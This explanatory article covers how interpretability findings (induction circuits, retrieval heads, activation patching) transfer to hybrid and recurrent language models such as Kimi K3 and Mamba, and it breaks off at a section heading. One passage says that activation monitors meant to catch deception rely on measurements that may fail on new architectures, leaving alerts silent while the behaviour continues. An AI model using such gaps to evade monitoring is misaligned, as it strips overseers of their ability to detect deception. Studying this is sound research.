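# Which interpretability findings survive when positional encodings and attention are replaced

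## The parts of a transformer that are being replaced

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given output and what each part contributes. Its best-known results on language models come from transformers with softmax attention in every layer and an explicit signal for word order. In these models, researchers found parts that continue repeated text, parts that retrieve a detail from much earlier in a prompt, and directions in the activations (the model's internal numbers) that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some proposed safety tools, such as monitors that check activations for signs of deception, build on these results. Since 2025, several developers have replaced most of the attention layers, dropped the signal for word order, or done both. The older results may or may not carry over to these newer designs.

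### Softmax attention and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, write one block of a model as two such additions:

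$$H = X + \mathrm{Mixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad X' = H + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(H))$$

Here $X$ holds the residual stream for all tokens, and Norm rescales it. The feed-forward network (FFN) works on each token separately. The mixer, which developers are replacing, is the only part that moves information from one token to another, so a model can use its context only through its mixers.

In a standard transformer the mixer is causal softmax attention. From each token's vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using learned matrices. The output for token $t$ is then a weighted average of values:

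$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The number $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. "Causal" means that the sums stop at $t$, so the output at each token doesn't depend on later tokens. A layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

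A softmax layer stores the key and value of every token separately in the KV cache, without merging or overwriting them. If a query matches one key well, the head can return that token's value almost unchanged from a hundred thousand tokens back. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a key whose score is 10 higher than another's receives about 22,000 times the weight.

Softmax attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows quadratically with the length of the text. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, notes that this can dominate the computation needed to run a model at 128,000 tokens. At that length, one head compares about eight billion pairs of tokens. Softmax attention has two further limits that matter for interpretability. First, a head's attention weights always sum to one, so the head must attend to some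 token even when none is useful. This is often the first token, which is then called an "attention sink". Second, a single layer has no memory that it updates as it reads, so it can look up information from earlier tokens but cannot store a running count and update it at each token.

### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer has exactly that kind of memory. SemiAnalysis (2026), in *Kimi K3*, derives the simplest version, linear attention, by deleting the softmax. Without the exponential and the normalisation, the output is $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$. The query no longer sits inside a nonlinear function, so it can move outside the sum, and what remains is one matrix that the layer can build up as it goes. Su and colleagues give the general form (up to a final output matrix), with vectors written as rows:

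$$S_t = F_t\, S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t$$

The state $S_t$ is a fixed-size matrix. Adding the matrix $k_t^{\top} v_t$ to the state stores the association between the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$. $F_t$ controls how much of the old state stays. The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by a query.

The fixed size is both the attraction and the weakness. In the model Kimi K3, according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each recurrent head keeps one 128 × 128 matrix where a softmax head would keep a cache entry per token. That is 16,384 numbers after ten tokens and still 16,384 after a million. Suppose nothing fades and a query exactly equals an old key $k_i$ of length one. The readout is

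$$k_i S_t = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The first term is the wanted value, and the rest is interference from everything else in the state. The interference vanishes only if the keys are all perpendicular, and a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 perpendicular directions. Storing more keys than that always causes some interference. A recurrent layer can therefore keep the gist of a long text, or a few items exactly, but not every token exactly.

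Much of the design work goes into $F_t$. The model RetNet uses a fixed decay, so every memory fades at a preset rate. Gated designs compute the decay from the current token. Mamba-2, from the family called state space models, fits the same equation with one decay number per head. DeltaNet adds a correction step that removes the old value stored under a key before writing the new one. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced with 58 co-authors, combines the correction with a separate decay for each channel of the key:

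$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t^{\top} k_t)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t^{\top} v_t$$

The entries of $\alpha_t$ set how fast each channel fades, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer overwrites. If a program assigns `x = 3` and later `x = 7`, and both lines produce the same key, plain linear attention adds the two values, so a later query for `x` returns a mixture. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of unit length, KDA erases what the state held under that key before writing the value for 7, so the query returns only that value.

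Softmax attention lacks this kind of rewriting. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, cites a theoretical result that, under standard complexity assumptions, alternating linear attention layers with full softmax attention layers solves formal problems that neither kind solves alone. Linear attention tracks a changing state, and full attention handles recall. The result concerns what such networks could compute and doesn't establish which layers a trained model uses for which job.

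Researchers also lose the weight $a_{t,i}$, which they can read directly from a softmax layer, because a recurrent layer never computes it. Unrolling the equation gives a substitute, in which the value of token $i$ is multiplied by $q_t F_t F_{t-1} \cdots F_{i+1} k_i^{\top}$. But these implicit weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a threshold or plot designed for softmax weights does not transfer directly.

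### Where word order comes from

The softmax attention formula does not depend on a token's position. For example, in a first attention layer without an added positional signal, the full stops in "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." attend to the same set of keys and values, so they get the same output.

Most transformers solve this with rotary positional encoding, or RoPE. It treats each query and key as a list of coordinate pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the absolute angles cancel and only the distance between the two tokens is left:

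$$(R_t q_t) \cdot (R_i k_i) = \text{a function of } q_t,\ k_i \text{ and } t - i$$

Different pairs turn at different speeds. Fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and slow ones distinguish long distances. Training does not normally adjust the speeds.

NoPE, for "no positional embeddings", leaves the rotation out. A deep causal model can still recover order, because after the first layer each token's representation can depend on the tokens before it. The representation of "bites" can then include information about "dog" in one sentence and "man" in the other, and the full stop can pick up the difference one layer later. Recurrent layers encode order more directly. An association written ten tokens ago has passed through ten copies of $F_t$ and one written two tokens ago through only two, so the state depends on the age of each association. In reading notes on Kimi Linear, jianyuh (2025)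 describes KDA's decay as a positional encoding that the model learns and adjusts to the text, unlike RoPE's fixed frequencies. This argument is based on the formula, and experiments would be needed to show that a trained model uses the decay this way.

Developers also reduce the computation attention requires without using recurrence. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, often a few hundred or a few thousand. These local layers are usually interleaved with global ones, which attend to the whole context. A common design uses RoPE in the local layers, where exact order matters most, and NoPE in the global ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, from August 2026, uses this design with 39 local layers and 13 global ones.

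### Kimi K3 and the other hybrids

A hybrid model combines many recurrent layers with a few softmax layers, so most of the stack is efficient and the softmax layers can still look up any token. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was the largest openly downloadable hybrid model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens of context. Its announcement presents KDA and a second change, called attention residuals, as the basis of the design.

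According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the released configuration has 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with softmax attention. Every fourth layer is a softmax layer, and so is the last. The softmax layers use gated multi-head latent attention (gated MLA), which still computes a softmax over the whole context. They cache a compressed "latent" vector of 512 numbers per token and reconstruct keys and values from it. An input-dependent gate scales the attention result, so a head can output almost nothing.

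No layer in K3 uses positional embeddings. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omits them from every layer. The serving project SGLang attributes K3's position information to the KDA recurrence. Kimi's diagram of the KDA layer also shows convolutions in the paths that produce the queries, keys and values, and these are another possible source. They are short convolutions, small filters that mix each token with the few just before it, so they carry local order regardless of KDA's decay.

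Much of the appeal is the saving in memory. According to SGLang, the growing cache takes 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers were MLA. At a million tokens, that is about 27 GB instead of 105 GB. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous generation, but this figure also includes the effects of new expert layers, data and training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention change.

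The switch was abrupt, since K3's trillion-parameter predecessor used softmax attention in every layer (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). The same paper describes K3's attention residuals, which may matter as much to interpretability as KDA. In an ordinary transformer, a layer receives one running sum of everything before it. In K3, a layer can attend over the outputs of earlier layers and weight them differently, so the residual stream at layer 40 no longer contains everything that layer 41 can read.

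Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, keeps most of this design. Kimi describes the model, announced in October 2026, as a post-trained version of K3, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same layer counts for it, 69 KDA layers and 24 global layers, with NoPE and attention residuals. But Moonshot converted the global layers to a gated form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small indexer first selects up to 2,048 tokens and the softmax runs over only those. At full context length, this is about one token in 500. Measurements made on K3's global layers therefore need repeating on K3.1 Pro, because tokens that the indexer doesn't select get no weight.

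Other developers have made different combinations. The layer counts below are Raschka's, and they leave out the feed-forward and expert layers.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Softmax layers | Positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 global, gated | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 KDA | 24 sparse, gated | none |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 global, gated | RoPE on part of each head |
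| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 global | none |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | none | 39 sliding-window, 13 global | RoPE in local layers only |
| Granite 4.1 30B | none | 64 global | RoPE |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 used the same pattern as its successor in the table, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every gated softmax layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H combined Mamba-2 with a few attention layers at uneven intervals. IBM's Granite 4.0 came in both Mamba-2 hybrid and conventional versions, but Granite 4.1 30B is a plain transformer, so not every change is toward hybrids.

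Conventional attention is still the majority design. In September 2026, Raschka counted 101 models in a curated gallery in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. Fifteen paired linear attention with softmax layers, and seven had Mamba or similar recurrent layers, including one with no attention. Another 27 mixed sliding-window and global attention. The count includes several variants of the same base model and does not measure how many people use each model.

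Differences between the models in the table are hard to attribute to a single change. Attention type and positional encoding vary separately, and gates, sparse selection and new residual connections often arrive in the same release. If a known mechanism is missing from Kimi K3, the recurrent layers are only one of several possible causes. Small models that differ in a single respect provide much better evidence about causes, although they are less like the systems people use.

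### Ablation and activation patching

Even when a model has attention weights, attention patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm behind them, according to Singh's survey. Researchers therefore intervene on the model, mostly in two ways.

Suppose a model reads "Anna has the red key and Ben has the blue key. The colour of Anna's key is" and answers "red". Its preference, the score for "red" minus the score for "blue", is 4. An ablation removes one component, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, and runs the prompt again. If the preference falls to 0.5, the model needed that head.

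The model may have needed the head only because it supplies something every prompt requires, in which case the head might carry no information about keys or colours. Activation patching tests for this with a second prompt in which Anna has the blue key and Ben the red one, so that the preference is −4. The researcher saves the head's output on the second prompt, then reruns the first prompt with the saved output replacing the original. If the preference changes from 4 to −3, the head carries the information that differs between the prompts and accounts for seven eighths of the gap. If the head served only a general purpose, its output would be nearly the same on both prompts, and the patch would change little.

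Su and colleagues tested hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention by deleting only the four largest coordinates at the input of each softmax layer. Average accuracy across their benchmarks fell by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to the intact model. The models clearly depend on these coordinates, but the deletion does not by itself show what they do, since it also gives the layers an input unlike any they received in training. Ablation can also hide a head's role if another component compensates for its removal.

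Both methods work on recurrent models, but less precisely. In a softmax layer, a researcher can patch the key and value of a single earlier token. A recurrent layer stores all its associations in one matrix, so patching its state replaces the layer's whole memory of the past. A researcher can intervene more precisely by changing the write, $k_t^{\top} v_t$, before it enters the state. In models with attention residuals, replacing the information available at some depth requires patching both the current output and the earlier outputs that later layers can still access.

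### Four senses in which a finding can survive

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks trained on different tasks form analogous features and connect them in analogous circuits. They presented it as speculation, based on a few features, such as curve detectors, that recur in several image-recognition networks.

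Replacing the attention layers is a hard test of that idea, but only if it is clear what counts as passing. The key example helps separate four things.

The *behaviour* survives if a model with the new layers still answers "red". Any benchmark can test this, but the result provides the least information about the model's internal workings.

The *algorithm* survives if the model reaches the answer by the same steps. A model could arrive at "red" by matching the last "Anna" to the earlier one and taking the colour attached to it, or by registering that Anna came first in the list and taking the first colour. Both methods work on this prompt, so telling them apart requires prompts on which they give different answers, usually combined with patching.

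The *component* survives if the same kind of part performs the computation. A softmax head might match one "Anna" to another in one model, while a recurrent state does so in a second model, with the steps otherwise unchanged. This difference may be minor for a theory of what networks learn, but it matters for a technique that edits attention heads.

The *measurement* survives if the instrument that found the mechanism in the old model still detects it in the new one. A KDA layer has no softmax weights, so a score computed from them can't show whether the mechanism is still there. Su and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with massive activations, which are entries in the residual stream many times larger than their neighbours. In ordinary transformers, researchers can follow these activations by ranking the tokens by size at each layer. In hybrids, the top-ranked token changes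 more often from layer to layer, and the ranking can mix up one token's path with another's. The large activations were still there, but to follow them the researchers had to choose a token by the attention it received and track that same token across layers.

In practice, one of these can survive without the others, and which one matters depends on the use. Someone forecasting what a hybrid model can do needs only the behaviour to survive. A monitor that reads a model's internals depends on the measurement, and if that fails, the monitor may stop raising alerts while the behaviour it was meant to catch continues.

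## Induction in models without softmax attention

Language models can continue a pattern after a single example. If a text has contained "A B" and "A" comes up again, a well-trained model predicts "B". Researchers call this induction, and they often study it with associative recall, a synthetic task in which a prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first half of one pair:

> A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

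The answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. The letters are the keys and the digits are the values. Attention layers also have key and value vectors, so "key token" and "value token" below always mean tokens in the prompt. The last C is the query token.

### The two-step circuit in transformers

One attention layer is not enough for this task. In the first layer, the vector at the token 3 contains only information about 3 and its position, so its key does not encode that C came before it. The query from the final C can match the earlier C, but attending there returns information about C rather than the token after it.

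Transformers overcome this with two heads in different layers. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the vector at 3 also contains "preceded by C". In a later layer, an induction head matches the query from the final C against that added information, attends to 3, and raises the score of 3 as the next token. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) traces this account to Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the circuit appears in transformers with at least two layers and that the training loss drops noticeably as the circuit forms.

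Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments fit the account. They used a version of the task with about 8,000 possible tokens and several queries per prompt. A two-layer transformer solved the task, but a one-layer transformer never did better than guessing, even when widened. Adding a convolution allowed the one-layer transformer to solve it too, presumably because the convolution gives each token information about its neighbour, as the first head otherwise would.

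Researchers can find induction heads in a transformer by reading its attention weights. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) does this for GPT-2 small, using a repeated sequence of tokens. In the second copy, an induction head attends from each token to the one that followed its first occurrence. This pattern appears as a diagonal line, the "induction stripe", on a plot of the weights. A matching score measures how strongly a head shows the pattern, and a copying score measures whether the head promotes the token it attends to. Head 1 of layer 5 has the highest matching score in GPT-2 small.

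### Seven architectures on the same task

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether other architectures learn the same two steps. They trained two-layer models of seven kinds from scratch: softmax attention, Mamba, DeltaNet, the older designs H3 and Hyena, BaseConv (which uses only convolutions), and Based (which alternates short convolutions with linear attention). The training set had about 100,000 prompts, each containing 32 pairs and one query, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They tried five widths for each architecture, from 16 to 256 numbers per token, and tuned the learning rate for each.

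They then used activation patching between the two layers. In the running example, this starts with replacing the first C with another letter, say G. The prompt no longer links C to 3, and the probability of 3 collapses. Next, they rerun the changed prompt but restore, at one token only, the vector that the first layer produced on the original prompt. If restoring the vector at the value token 3 brings the answer back, the first layer had already stored C there, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the final C brings the answer back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. If restoring it at the first C brings the answer back, the second layer must do both steps.

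The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, at width 256. Guessing among the 32 values in the prompt would give about 3%.

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
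| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The mechanism differs clearly between two groups of models. Attention and Based store the pair at the value token and look it up in the second layer. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer has already reached the final C before the second layer starts. H3 and BaseConv barely learned the task, so their results provide little evidence about mechanism.

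Mamba's second layer is unnecessary. At width 256, Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two, whereas one-layer attention and one-layer Based failed. Among the five two-layer Mamba models in this comparison, only the one of width 32 performed the retrieval in the second layer.

Attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62% without position embeddings, which give it an explicit signal for word order.

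Arora and colleagues called the one-layer solution "direct retrieval" and at first contrasted it with induction. These results suggest that Mamba produces the same behaviour without the induction algorithm, but they don't settle the question, because patching between layers can't show what happens within a layer.

### What Mamba's short convolution does

A recurrent layer on its own should have much the same problem as a single attention layer. It adds $k_t^{\top} v_t$ to its state and computes both $k_t$ and $v_t$ from the vector at token $t$. When the layer reads 3, it can store 3 only under a key made from 3, so a later query for C would find C instead of 3.

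Mamba removes this obstacle by applying a short convolution before anything enters the state. The standard filter has width 4, covering the current token and the three before it. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with shorter filters. The model could still learn associative recall at width 2, which covers the current token and the previous one. Performance fell to nearly zero when the filter covered only the current token, and also when they deleted the convolution.

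They then patched inside the layer, again changing the key token but this time restoring the output of the convolution. Ten of the Mamba models in their sweep of widths and learning rates had learned the task to a useful degree. In nine of them, the answer returned when they restored the first layer's convolution output at the *next key* (F in the running example). The width-4 filter at F covers 2, C, 3 and F, so its output can contain both C and its value 3, and the layer can store 3 under C there. In its second layer, the tenth model carried the key to the value token, as a transformer does.

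Arora and colleagues therefore concluded that Mamba does perform induction. One part of the layer associates the two tokens and another retrieves the association later. They had missed this with their first patches because both steps happen between the two places they measured.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derived the smallest version of this circuit. They stripped a one-layer Mamba down to a width-2 convolution followed by linear attention. The layer first makes two copies of each token's vector, and the convolution shifts one copy by a position, so each step sees the previous token beside the current one. The layer uses the previous token as the key and the current one as the value. For a query token $q_t$ the output is

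$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, (x_{\tau-1} \cdot q_t)$$

where $x_\tau$ is the vector for token $\tau$. If all token vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the product in brackets is 1 where the preceding token equals the query and 0 elsewhere. With C as the query, one term survives, and it is the vector for 3.

A real model has too few dimensions for perpendicular vectors, so it stores nearly perpendicular ones and accepts some interference. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that files items under compressed codes. For a single query they estimate the chance of correct recall as

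$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \log V}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the width of the token vectors, $N$ the size of the state per channel, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With a vocabulary of 1,024 and $N = 16$, the formula gives a required width of about 66 for 98% recall of 16 pairs, and about 164 for 64 pairs. Softmax attention has no comparable limit. So even where a recurrent layer runs the same algorithm, it will start to fail at a number of pairs that depends on its size.

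To check that training finds this solution, Koren and colleagues multiplied out the learned weights of a trained linear model. The products had almost exactly the predicted form, in which the query interacts only with the stored previous token and the output contains only the stored current one. Recall failed completely when they removed the convolution. Full Mamba models with gates and nonlinearities followed the same kind of curve after one constant was adjusted, but this is weaker support because the derivation covers only the simplified model.

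The width-2 circuit also shows that the algorithm does not require the late write that Arora and colleagues found in ordinary Mamba. At F, a width-2 filter covers only 3 and F, so the layer has to join C and 3 at the value token. Mamba's wider filter still reaches C at F, which allows the one-token delay.

### Whether the convolution is indispensable

Okpekpe and Orvieto think the convolution matters less than some reports suggest. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that recurrent models learn recall only within a very narrow range of learning rates, which a coarse search can miss. In their ablations, Mamba's core was robust to the removal of the convolution. If they are right, some models reported to be incapable of recall without a convolution were just not trained successfully. Arora and colleagues searched a thousandfold range of learning rates, but a narrow working range could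 have fallen between two of the rates they tried.

The most controlled comparison is in Boesch and Wee's *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026). They built one-layer models, each with about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers, and compared them with and without the convolution. With 32 pairs and identical training settings, the convolution raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 0.518 to 0.983 and a Mamba-2 model's from 0.151 to 0.592.

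Tuning the learning rates raised Gated DeltaNet's score without a convolution to 0.870, compared with 0.999 with one, so most of its apparent dependence on the convolution had come from poor tuning. Mamba-2 without a convolution did not exceed 0.172. The difference may come from DeltaNet's correction step, which Mamba-2 lacks. That step could make what remains stored for C depend on the 3 that follows. This explanation is a conjecture from the update rules.

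The conflict remains for Mamba itself. Boesch and Wee used their own version of Mamba-2, which they say trains less well than the official one, and their models are tiny. The evidence is mixed on whether some training recipe could produce recall without the convolution. But patches inside the layer show directly that trained models that have a convolution use it for the association, which is a separate question.

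Okpekpe and Orvieto also argue that one-layer Mamba does not develop induction heads, because its loss falls smoothly during training. A smooth loss curve is weak evidence about which algorithm the model learned. In the same experiments, a one-layer transformer showed a sharp drop in loss like the one that accompanies induction heads, but it could not solve the task. A sharp drop can therefore occur without working induction, and a circuit that fits in one layer may form without one.

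### When the two tokens are not neighbours

Associative recall is unusually easy for convolutions because the value always comes right after the key. Ordinary text is less regular. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which should continue with "John". Other words can come between "John" and "chicken", so a filter with a fixed reach of four tokens connects them poorly.

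They therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates each string by expanding symbols into shorter sequences, which gives the string a hidden tree structure. The last symbol of each expansion is the "parent" of the others. The prompt ends with one of the symbols, and the model has to produce its parent. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so counting positions does not help.

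The architectures divided much as before. Attention and Based stored the association at the value token, as did BaseConv, which learned this task. Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena and H3 used one-layer retrieval. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, which is surprising because it had seemed to depend on adjacent pairs.

This time, Mamba without the convolution still scored 93.4% at width 256, a little below the full model and above Based at 92.2%. When the researchers patched between the layers, the answer now returned at the *value* token. With no convolution to join the pair, the model had split induction across two layers, as a transformer does. The first layer's recurrence associated the pair, and the second layer retrieved the answer.

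Mamba's recurrent layers can perform both of the roles that attention heads have in a transformer. It is unclear why this happens on Treecall but not on associative recall. The Treecall models handled only 20 symbols, and the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others, so part of the score comes from memorised statistics. When the test used only combinations absent from training, even the attention model's score fell from 95.62% to 68.12%. But the patching results were largely the same on those combinations, so the mechanisms don't seem to be a by-product of memorising.

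### The circuit in a pretrained Mamba

All of these models were small and trained on artificial tasks. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model trained on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The search was part of a wider comparison that also covered learned features. They worked backwards from the model's output with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a replaced value can affect the output only along chosen routes, while everything else keeps its original value.

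Their prompts had the form "A B ... A", with random tokens and a gap of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. They averaged over 128 prompts for each gap. They first replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time, with the state from a prompt that had another token in place of B. Doing this in layer 17 (counting from 0) lowered the score of B by 8.1 to 10.2, while in layer 20 it lowered the score by only 0.7 to 2.0. Most other layers had little effect, although layer 12 lowered it by about 2 at the two longest gaps.

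The next experiments tested at which token the information entered the state of layer 17. Replacing the layer's input to the state at A or at B had no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. At that same token, patching the part of the convolution's input that came from B lowered the score by 9.1 to 15.2, and patching the part that came from A lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4. The convolution in layer 17 therefore joins A and B at the token after B, and the state carries the pair to the second A.

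Wang and colleagues named this delay the "off-by-one" motif. They also saw it in indirect object identification, where the model should complete a sentence such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon". Information about each name entered the state at the token after it. They could not explain why the delay forms.

In both accounts, the convolution makes the association and the state does the retrieval, within one layer. In the running example, Wang and colleagues would place the write at F, where Arora and colleagues found it in nine of their ten small models. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, because the groups found the same odd delay in models that differ greatly in size and training.

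The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Wang and colleagues say that Mamba and the transformer implement the same induction algorithm, though they concede that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative. Arora and colleagues stress that models with similar accuracy can work differently inside. The layer also differs, since the small models used their first layer and Mamba-130M uses layer 17. The evidence has a gap because Wang's induction prompts put A and B side by side, which is the case a convolution can handle. The Treecall result suggests that a pretrained Mamba might also use two layers when related words are further apart. Arora and colleagues think this could explain induction-like mechanisms that other researchers have reported in Mamba models trained on natural language.

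### Similar states as evidence of induction

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for induction in Mamba without patching. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, they gave the model repeated sequences and compared its recurrent states at matching positions. The states had high cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction, and they grew in size as the context repeated. From this, the researchers concluded that Mamba recognises repeated patterns, but that induction emerges only over longer contexts than in a transformer.

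To show induction in a recurrent model, an experiment has to change the earlier pair of tokens and find that the prediction changes with it. Similar states at two positions can't establish induction, and neither can a growing state. A recurrent state depends heavily on the last few tokens because older ones fade, so two positions with the same recent tokens will tend to have similar states even in a model that never copies anything. We would also expect the state to grow in a layer that keeps adding to its memory, whether or not the layer later uses what it stored.

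In the same paper, Mohan and colleagues compare circuits in Mamba and a transformer and report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. They warn that features that look alike often encode different information. They used patching to test other circuits in Mamba and found clear effects, but they did not use it to test induction.

Their claim about longer contexts also seems to conflict with the patching results. Wang and colleagues found that patching lowered the score of B by 9.65 after one earlier occurrence, only eight tokens back. Transformers may still detect repetitions sooner, but testing this fairly would require giving both models the same prompts and measuring their predictions.

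### How much of induction survives

The better recurrent designs still show induction behaviour, up to a limit that depends on the size of the state. Mamba and DeltaNet nearly match attention on 32 pairs, while H3 fails almost entirely. Mamba also uses the same algorithm as a transformer, joining two tokens, storing the result and retrieving it by matching, though usually with the one-token delay. The evidence for this is strong because it comes from interventions in both small and pretrained models. Whether DeltaNet uses this algorithm is still an open question, because Arora and colleagues patched inside the layer only in Mamba.

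The components of the induction circuit do not survive, because a convolution replaces the previous-token head and a recurrent state replaces the induction head. A technique that removes or strengthens induction heads therefore cannot be applied to a pure Mamba model.

The standard measurement also fails, because a matching score needs softmax weights. Using the recurrence's implicit weights instead could mislead, because the pair enters the state late, at F. From the second C, the weight would fall on F, so a score that checks the weight on 3 would be low even in a model that performs induction well. Patching still works if it is applied inside the layer.

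These results may not carry over to a model like Kimi K3. Its KDA layers have the parts that Mamba uses, including short convolutions, but K3 also has softmax layers. Based shows that a convolution can make the association and a later layer of a different kind can retrieve it. In a hybrid, a convolution might prepare the pair and a softmax head might look it up.

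## How hybrid models divide the work of retrieval

In-context retrieval means finding a particular detail earlier in the prompt, such as the phone number that follows a name. Induction is a simple case in which the model looks up the token it has just read. In a hybrid model, either the softmax attention layers or the recurrent layers could do the retrieval. The first studies attributed nearly all of it to the softmax layers and described the recurrent layers as holding a compressed summary of the text. Experiments from late 2026 found a larger role for the recurrent layers, which largely determine which item the softmax heads after them look up.

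### Evidence for a few retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary transformers by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model to repeat it. They scored each attention head by how often the token it attended to most was both in the hidden sentence and the token the model was writing. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the sentence. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. With the high-scoring heads masked, the models still wrote fluent sentences but made up the content.

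*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) splits retrieval into two steps. For example, a prompt might list a dictionary, one entry per line, including "scallops:84". A *gather* head collects information about "scallops" and "84" at the line break that ends the entry. In a later layer, an *aggregate* head attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and takes the value from the one that matches the question. These two steps resemble the induction circuit.

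They tested the account on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model must give the letter of the right option. They cut Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, down to its first 18 layers and kept a single head in each of the last two of those. The cut model scored 66%. Removing either head lowered this to about 25%, the level of guessing, while the score on knowledge tests stayed at 39%. The drop was this large partly because the cut model had no other heads that could compensate. In the full model, removing the same aggregate head lowered accuracy on a 20-entry dictionary from 85.6% to 62%.

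Pure recurrent models also performed both steps, but the steps were less distinct and spread over more heads. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, the attention layers performed the aggregate step. Disabling nine attention heads at the last token cut the model's MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though every recurrent layer was intact.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) concluded from experiments on the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. When they switched off all attention while the models were writing their answers, retrieval of a hidden sentence fell to 0%, and giving the models the text and question twice did not help. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval.

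The experiment shows that retrieval needs attention, but it does not establish the second half of that conclusion, which is a stronger claim. Switching off attention would also give 0% if recurrent layers determined what to look for and attention then looked it up.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) turned a transformer into a hybrid by keeping its best retrieval heads and training recurrent heads to imitate the rest. With no attention heads, the 1B-parameter Llama version answered 13.2% of dictionary questions. With 10 of the original 512 heads, it answered 99%. This is strong evidence that very little attention is enough, but the recurrent heads that imitated the other 502 could have been preparing the information the ten attention heads needed.

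### Where retrieval appears in Qwen3.5

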